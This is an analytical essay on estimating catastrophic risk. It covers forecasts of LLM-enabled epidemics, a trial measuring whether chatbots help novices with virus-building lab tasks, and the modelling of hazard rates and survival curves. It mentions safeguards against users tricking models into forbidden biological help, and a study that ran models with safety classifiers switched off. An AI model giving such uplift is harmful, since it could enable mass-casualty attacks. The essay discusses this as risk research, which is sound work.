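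Treating the two goals separately therefore works only if safety measures can make up for the extra danger. In Clancy's extension of the model, the perils last 50 years on average once they begin, so starting them a year early adds about 2% to the total extinction risk, and the annual risk has to fall by about 2% to compensate. He estimates that an ordinary year of science lowers mortality by only 0.26%. If that year of science also lowered the extinction rate by 0.26%, the break-even values of the future would rise by about 17%, to 111 years for the experts' forecasts and 22,246 years for the superforecasters' with realistic health. The rest of the 2% would have to come from work aimed directly at biological risks.

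## An onset defined by a capability: forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

Clancy calculated an onset of 2037 or 2038, but no visible event would mark it. The Forecasting Research Institute later asked forecasters instead how much the risk would rise after an observable event. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic would be if large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, acquired certain abilities.

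### Asking for the step directly

The forecasts are for an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. Participants gave its probability without any condition, and also for thirteen scenarios in which language models have reached a particular level of ability. In one scenario, a model matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers the troubleshooting of laboratory experiments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study, gives the experts' medians:

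| Condition | Risk of an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' answers were similar, unlike in the tournament.

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their most advanced models proprietary and protect them against users who try to trick them into giving forbidden help. Governments would require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. Experts gave the 0.4% forecast for the influenza scenario, so the drop is from 1.25%, not from the 1.5% mentioned shortly before it in the study's abstract. In the experts' view, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The tournament had no comparable question.

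In a step-function model, the 0.3% is the rate before the onset, the 1.5% is the rate after it, and the onset is the date when an AI model passes the test. The forecasters estimate both rates directly and testing supplies the date, so the modeller has nothing to solve for. Unlike in Clancy's calculation, a mistake about the onset year therefore does not change the rate.

One complication is that the unconditional 0.3% already allows for the chance that models will pass the test. If a forecaster gave this a 10% chance, their 0.3% would be a weighted average of 1.5% in worlds where models pass and 0.17% in worlds where they don't. The step would then be 1.33 percentage points instead of 1.2.

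The other complication is that a conditional forecast reflects both what a capability would cause and what its arrival would indicate about AI progress. The scenarios assume that the evaluation takes place in the first quarter of 2026, and the risk is for 2028. A forecaster who expected models to pass in the 2030s would take an early pass as a sign that AI was advancing unusually fast, and would expect even more capable models by 2028. Some of the 1.2 points may therefore come from the risk posed by those later models. The forecasts also don't specify when between early 2026 and 2028 the risk would rise, or whether it would later fall.

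### The onset arrives early

Between December 2024 and February 2025, most participants thought models would not match the virologists until after 2030. TIME reported that they did not know SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, was already giving the test to AI systems. By April 2025, OpenAI's model o3 had matched the top virologists. Models had probably also met the condition of a second scenario, which concerned long written answers to questions about biological threats.

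Taken literally, this means that the onset came in 2025, at least twelve years before Clancy's date, and that the risk for 2028 is 1.5%. It would also be one of Clancy's "too late" cases, in which a pause in science can no longer delay the danger.

Forecasters do not seem to have drawn that conclusion. Some months after o3's result, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to estimate the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median was again 0.3%, although this question also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, so at least three-quarters of the respondents gave less than 1.5%. This group had a different mix of people from the earlier one, and some respondents may not have heard about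 o3's score. Even so, the new median should have been much higher if the earlier conditional forecasts had predicted how informed people would react.

When a model passes a test years earlier than forecast, either AI has advanced faster than people expected or the test was a weaker sign of dangerous ability than they thought. Someone who draws the second conclusion can reasonably lower the 1.5% they would have given beforehand. A conditional forecast depends on how the forecaster imagines the event, and the real event may be quite different.

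Testers can observe that a model has passed the test, but not the rise in risk. A year without an epidemic is only about 1.01 times as likely at an annual risk of 0.3% as at 1.5%. It would take nearly 250 such years for the evidence to favour the lower rate by 20 to one. An epidemic in 2028 would favour the higher rate by five to one, provided investigators could establish that people had caused it.

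### A trial with novices

The argument for treating the test as an onset is that lack of skill has been the main barrier to making bioweapons. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a co-author of the 2025 study, told TIME that the necessary expertise "could become accessible to many, many more people". But the test is run on models alone, so it doesn't measure what a person can do with a model's help, which is what the risk depends on.

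Clancy had cited a 2023 working paper in which language models acted as tutors for developing bioweapons, and noted the criticism that the paper did not compare the models with a search engine. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on five tasks that represent the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and about half, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. These models included o3, which had already matched the virologists.

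Four of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they found, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. It suggested that models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, more people with models completed the step than people without them. The most likely interpretation of these results is that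 the models helped a little.

A fivefold improvement for novices looks very unlikely with these models and tasks, since it is well outside that range. But epidemic risk could still rise fivefold, as the experts forecast, without such an improvement. More people might attempt an attack if they expected help, and models might be more useful to people with some training, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask better questions. The trial also used models that are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating its results as a worst case. However, the trial was easier than a real attempt in one respect, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials.

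The results surprised most of the 77 people who had forecast them in Parry and colleagues' survey. Their median forecasts were 12% success with the internet alone and 27% with language models. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%, though the samples were too small to be sure of the ranking. However, the virologists' medians imply that models make success 1.3 times as likely, which is closer to the trial's combined estimate than the superforecasters' factor of two.

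Forecasters in the two studies underestimated how soon models would do well on a difficult test and overestimated how much such models would help a beginner with laboratory work. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimated probability of an outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, perhaps because the two errors partly cancel in a forecast of risk.

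The result of a laboratory trial could also mark an onset. Parry and colleagues asked respondents to imagine the trial repeated in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of the people with models succeeded and 5% of those without, the median forecast for the risk of an outbreak in 2028 was 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it was 1.3%. These respondents would thus be less alarmed by a fivefold increase in laboratory success than the experts in the earlier study were by a test score.

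They did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the group with models was 7% success in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Marking the onset by a 25% success rate instead of the virology test would therefore move it from 2025 to after 2030, by their forecasts, and shrink the step from 1.2 percentage points to about 0.4. Choosing a marker takes as much judgment as Clancy's choice of 2037, although it is easier to see what the judgment is about.

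Any such marker also reduces a gradual process to a single date. In *Bird flu poses bigger pandemic threat than AI-generated virus*, Pickover quotes the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, who says that engineering a harmful pathogen still takes technologically sophisticated people, even with advanced AI, but that "the barriers to entry are going to decrease over time". He also expects the ability to detect and respond to new threats to improve. On this view, the risk does not change abruptly when a model first matches a team of virologists.

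### How deadly would the epidemics be?

Even if the step of 1.2 percentage points is right, calculating Clancy's *d* from it also requires the average share of humanity that such an epidemic kills. The survey provides only a minimum of 100,000 deaths, or about 0.0012% of the world's population. The table shows how *d* depends on the average.

| Average deaths per epidemic | Share of humanity | *d* | Where the figure comes from |
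|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.0012% | 0.000015% | The survey's minimum |
| 14 million | 0.18% | 0.0021% | Needed to match the tournament superforecasters' *d* |
| 260 million | 3.2% | 0.0385% | Needed to match the tournament biorisk experts' *d* |
| 880 million | 11% | 0.13% | Needed to reach Clancy's break-even with realistic health |

The average human-caused epidemic would have to kill about as many people as the World Health Organization estimates covid-19 did in 2020 and 2021 to match the superforecasters' *d*, and some 2,600 times as many as the survey's threshold to match the experts'. A fivefold increase in the frequency of epidemics can therefore have a negligible or a very large effect on *d*, depending on the average death toll, which nobody in the survey gave.

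One estimate of the average number of deaths per epidemic is far below both of the tournament's values. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers a case in which AI assistance raises the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. This adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. With that average, an increase of 1.2 percentage points in the annual probability would give a *d* of 0.0002%, a tenth of the superforecasters' value.

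A power law gives similar numbers. If the pattern in the tournament's forecasts also held down to 100,000 deaths, with the whole of humanity as the upper limit, the average death toll would be about 2 million for the experts and 4.5 million for the superforecasters, and *d* would be between 0.0003% and 0.0007%. These estimates are rough because the pattern comes from forecasts about much larger pandemics, and attacks intended to kill as many people as possible might not follow it.

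Comparing the two surveys gives a very different answer. The tournament's biorisk experts put the annual risk before 2030 of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity, or 80 million people, at about 0.18%. The experts in the 2025 study put the annual risk of any human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. If both estimates are right, roughly 60% of such epidemics would kill more than 80 million people. Using the tournament superforecasters' estimate of 0.04% instead gives 13%. The 60% figure is hard to believe, and the simplest explanation is that the two groups of experts disagree about the danger. Combining one group's estimate of frequency with the other's estimate of severity could therefore produce a view that nobody holds.

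The two kinds of event also differ somewhat. Parry and colleagues count both accidental and deliberate releases as human-caused, so the escape of a natural virus from a laboratory would qualify under their definition but not under the tournament's question. Natural viruses may well cause many of the smaller epidemics but few of the worst.

The annual extinction rate, on which Clancy's verdict mostly depends, is even harder to estimate from these forecasts. An epidemic that ended humanity would kill 80,000 times as many people as one with 100,000 deaths. AI might make the smaller epidemic much more likely without doing the same for extinction, because making a known virus is a different problem from designing one that could kill everyone.

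Forecasters could supply much of the missing information by answering the same conditional question for several death tolls, for example 100,000, 10 million, 1% of humanity and 10%. This would produce a separate step for each level of severity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* describes a system that could do this with little effort. It collects weekly forecasts from several AI models, which can cover many dates and levels of severity without fatigue. These include forecasts of how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. The models now come close to superforecasters' accuracy on a standard forecasting test. However, that test scores them on questions that resolve, and there is no record of human-caused epidemics at these death tolls that could be used to check whether the models' estimates of severity are better than the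 experts'.

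## Fitting the shape of the risk curve instead of assuming it

A forecast for a single date gives one point on a risk curve. Forecasters can also draw the whole curve by spreading their probability over all the years in which a catastrophe might happen. In 2020, members of an online forum did this for existential catastrophe, using a tool from the research organisation Ought that let them assign a probability to any range of years. By late September they had drawn eight curves. In the average of these curves, the probability of a catastrophe before 2120 was 19.3%, equivalent to about 0.2% a year, and the most dangerous year was 2040.

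### How eight people drew the curve

A curve of this kind gives the probability, as seen from today, that the catastrophe happens in a particular year. To get the hazard rate for that year, one divides by the probability that no catastrophe has happened earlier:

h(t) = f(t)/[1 − F(t − 1)].

Here f(t) is the probability assigned to year *t* and F(t − 1) is the total for all earlier years. If someone puts 20% on the years before 2060 and 0.4% on 2060, the hazard rate in 2060 is 0.4%/0.8, or 0.5%. Dividing by the chance of survival raises the averaged curve by at most 24%, because that chance is still 80.7% at the end, so the hazard rate peaks in 2040 or slightly later.

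One contributor built a curve from Metaculus questions. Forecasters on the site had estimated a 9.2% chance of a catastrophe killing more than 95% of humanity by 2100. The contributor thought complete extinction less likely and assigned 6% to AI, 1% to nuclear war and 0.4% to biological risks. The contributor took the dates for AI from a Metaculus question on when an AI catastrophe would occur, used forecasts of the next war between great powers to date a nuclear war, and chose a deliberately vague spread of dates for biological risks. AI makes up four-fifths of the total, so the curve's shape depends largely on one set of forecasts about AI. Its height is also uncertain, since forecasters on another Metaculus question put the risk of extinction by 2100 at only 2%.

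Other contributors used simpler methods. Some multiplied their own forecast of when AGI would arrive by a 50% chance that it would go badly, and one of them conceded, when questioned, that 40% might have been better. Another lowered Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 slightly and gave more weight to the years when AGI seemed likely. The peak in 2040 is therefore mostly a guess from 2020 about when AGI would arrive, and the 19.3% is not independent of Ord's estimate. One contributor drew a curve that made a catastrophe in the 2030s seven times as likely as one in the 2090s, but doubted having strong enough evidence for such a large difference.

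The eight were also volunteers on a forum where many people worry about AI. One said they listened mainly to people who had shown they could reason seriously about strange futures, and could not name one whose estimate was below about 10%. Another replied that people who think the risk is low have little reason to spend time demonstrating such reasoning, so this rule selects pessimists. The same objection applies to the thread's average. The contributors also disagreed about what they were dating, because at least one counted the catastrophe from the moment it became too late to prevent, which could be long before the last death. The curve is now mainly of historical interest, as an early attempt to ask directly for the shape of the risk.

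### Why the expected rate falls when the danger stays the same

Averaging several people's survival curves can produce a declining hazard rate that none of them expects. The hazard rate of the averaged curve is a weighted average of the individual rates, and each person's weight is the chance they gave of surviving to that year. Pessimists' weights shrink faster than optimists', so the average falls even if each person expects a constant rate.

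The same thing happens within one person's beliefs. Suppose someone gives equal credence to a constant annual risk of 1% and to no risk at all. After *n* years of survival, their expected rate is

1% × 0.99^n/(1 + 0.99^n).

This is 0.5% at the start, 0.38% after 50 years and 0.27% after 100, because survival is evidence for the safe hypothesis.

In general, the expected rate falls each year by approximately the variance of the person's beliefs about the rate. In the example the standard deviation is 0.005, so the variance is 0.000025 and the rate falls by 0.0025 percentage points in the first year. Dividing by the expected rate gives a useful approximation for short periods:

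fractional fall = cumulative risk over the period × (standard deviation/mean)².

A small cumulative risk therefore produces a small fall in the annual rate unless the person's beliefs are very spread out. Clancy used the tournament's forecasts of engineered pandemics to derive annual rates that decline after 2050, by 19% for superforecasters and 86% for biorisk experts. He compares the period from 2030 to 2050 with the period from 2050 to 2100. Their midpoints are 35 years apart, and the superforecasters expected a risk of only about 2% over 35 years. If the standard deviation of their beliefs equalled the mean, uncertainty would lower the rate by about 2%.

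Much wider uncertainty could explain all of the superforecasters' decline. Someone who in 2030 gave a 10% chance to an annual rate of 0.65%, and otherwise expected no engineered pandemics, would forecast the same decline. That is a reasonable opinion for a person who doubts that anyone can make such a weapon. Reproducing the experts' decline would require a 9% chance of a 6.6% annual rate, or one pandemic every fifteen years, and a 91% chance of no risk. Any mixture of constant rates that matches the experts' medians must include a rate at least that high. Uncertainty about a constant rate therefore probably explains only part of the experts' decline. It cannot explain the rise after 2030 in either group, because it can only lower the expected rate over time.

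Treating an uncertain rate as known is the opposite mistake. A commenter on *Existential risk modelling with continuous time Markov* points out that Ord's estimates already include his uncertainty about the rate, so a model that compounds them as fixed rates will exaggerate the risk once humanity has survived for some time.

The cause of the decline matters for policy. In Thorstad's model, someone who gives equal credence to a permanent risk of 20% per century and a permanent risk of 0.01% per century would value cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* at only *fv*, where *v* is the value of one century. A second person might be certain that the risk will decline, yet assign the same probability of survival to every future date. Even detailed forecasts of when a catastrophe will happen would be identical for these two people, but the second would value the same cut at about 556*fv*.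 The first person thinks that most of the risk a policy could remove is in a world that will remain dangerous, where surviving one century gains little, while the second expects survivors to reach safety.

### The missing second run

Statisticians have known about this problem since the 1970s, and it recently arose in research on AI agents. Researchers plot an agent's chance of completing a task against the time a human would need for it. The failure rate per minute appears to fall as tasks get longer, and Ord concluded from such curves that agents become less likely to fail as they proceed. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that many of these curves could equally come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate but differ in difficulty. The rate could even rise within every task. In one simulation with constant rates, the usual fit gave a shape parameter of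 0.53, where 1 means a constant rate and lower values mean a falling one.

Zhao's solution is to run each task more than once. If all tasks of a given length are equally difficult, success on one run does not predict success on the next, and the chance of two successes is the square of the chance of one. If difficulty varies, an agent that succeeds once probably had an easy task and is more likely to succeed again. Agreement between runs therefore helps separate differences between tasks from changes within a task, provided the runs are otherwise independent.

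We cannot rerun the next century to see how often humanity survives, so the nearest substitute is to ask forecasters for the beliefs behind their curves. They could give probabilities for different constant rates of risk and, separately, for whether and when something will end the danger.

### Three structures fitted to the same forecasts

Sandberg (2017), in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, examined how humanity's chance of survival changes over time under constant, correlated and transition risks. Muñoz Morán later assumed different paths of risk over time. Sepulveda-Jimenez instead fits three structures to forecasts to estimate the probability that civilization suffers an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years. The published abstract doesn't mention a journal or peer review, so the results are provisional.

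The first structure is a time-of-perils model. The second is a Markov chain, in which the world moves between several states and any of several causes can bring about collapse. One state could be a great-power war, which would probably raise many other risks while it lasted. This structure gives the probability of collapse by any date as well as the total probability. In the third, the annual rate of collapse depends on the unobserved paths of technological capability and governance, similar to how the rate in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model depends on technology and safety policy.

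The Bayesian fit starts with prior beliefs about the rates, then gives more weight to values that make the observed forecasts more probable. Only the natural background rate has direct empirical support, from the survival record of *Homo sapiens*. The priors for the other rates link them through a common factor, so learning that one risk is high raises the estimates of the rest. The strength of this link is an assumption. If the logarithms of two rates have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5, learning that the first rate is ten times higher than expected raises the median estimate of the second about threefold. That increase would range from none with zero correlation to tenfold with perfect correlation.

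The evidence is the tournament's forecasts of extinction by 2100. Sepulveda-Jimenez uses a hierarchical likelihood, which treats each group's forecast as a noisy measurement of a shared underlying value and also estimates how much the groups differ. This is a compromise between merging the groups and analysing them separately. With so few groups, however, it is hard to estimate how much such groups usually differ. The forecasts also lack a figure for pathogens. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, the main tournament asked about extinction from AI, nuclear war and natural causes other than disease, but not from pathogens.

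The forecasts and the model also concern different outcomes. Participants forecast extinction, whereas the model estimates unrecoverable collapse, which some people could survive. Sepulveda-Jimenez connects the two with a parameter, κ, and finds that its estimate after fitting is practically the same as the prior. If κ is read as the share of collapses that end in extinction, this is because the forecasts fit many values of κ. A 6% chance of extinction is consistent with a 6% chance of a collapse that always kills everyone, and with a 12% chance of a collapse that does so half the time. Distinguishing these cases would require forecasts of both extinction and collapse.

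The median probability of collapse within 1,000 years ranges from about 1% to about 49%, depending on the model's structure. These figures are equivalent to constant risks of 0.1% and 6.5% per century. The difference is larger than the uncertainty within any single model, and Sepulveda-Jimenez attributes almost all of it to the choice of structure. The standard diagnostics show that the computation converged, which can happen even when the model is badly chosen.

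The range may overstate the disagreement between structures. The lowest median, 1%, is labeled "post-alignment", and the highest, 49%, comes from the "observational" version of the causal model. If "post-alignment" means that humanity has already solved the problem of making AI systems share its aims, the 1% estimate covers a narrower and more favorable case than the 49% estimate. Part of the gap would then reflect how much solving that problem reduces the risk.

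### Why forecasts to 2100 do not reveal the risk after 2100

Even without that complication, the range would be wide, because two curves that are identical until 2100 and different afterwards fit a forecast for 2100 equally well. Their relative probability therefore stays the same as in the prior, no matter how many forecasters took part or how skilled they were.

The table shows how much this leaves open. It extends the median forecasts of extinction by 2100 that the Forecasting Research Institute reported to 1,000 years from the end of 2022, under four assumptions about the rate after 2100.

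| Annual rate after 2100, compared with the average rate before | Superforecasters, extinction within 1,000 years | Domain experts, extinction within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1% | 6% |
| One-tenth | 2.2% | 13% |
| The same | 12% | 55% |
| Twice as high | 22% | 78% |

All four rows in a column match that group's forecast exactly. The choice of row changes the superforecasters' figure by a factor of 22 and the experts' by a factor of 13, while the two groups' forecasts for 2100 differ by a factor of six.

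Forecasts for 2100 can influence the later rate only through assumptions that connect the two periods. The common factor in Sepulveda-Jimenez's prior could be one such assumption, and a fixed ratio between the rates during and after the perils would be another. With either, a high forecast for this century can raise the estimate for later ones. But the modeller chooses the connection, and forecasts for 2100 cannot be used to test it. Sepulveda-Jimenez concludes that any single figure for long-term existential risk reflects the modeller's assumptions more than the world. This is fair for a horizon of 1,000 years but too strong for the period before 2100, where the forecasts constrain the total.

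To learn what forecasters believe about the later rate, someone would have to ask them how likely a catastrophe is between 2100 and 2200 if none happens before 2100. The 2020 contributors were nearly asked this, but their tool grouped every date from 2120 onward with "never", and 80.7% of their average probability fell in that category.
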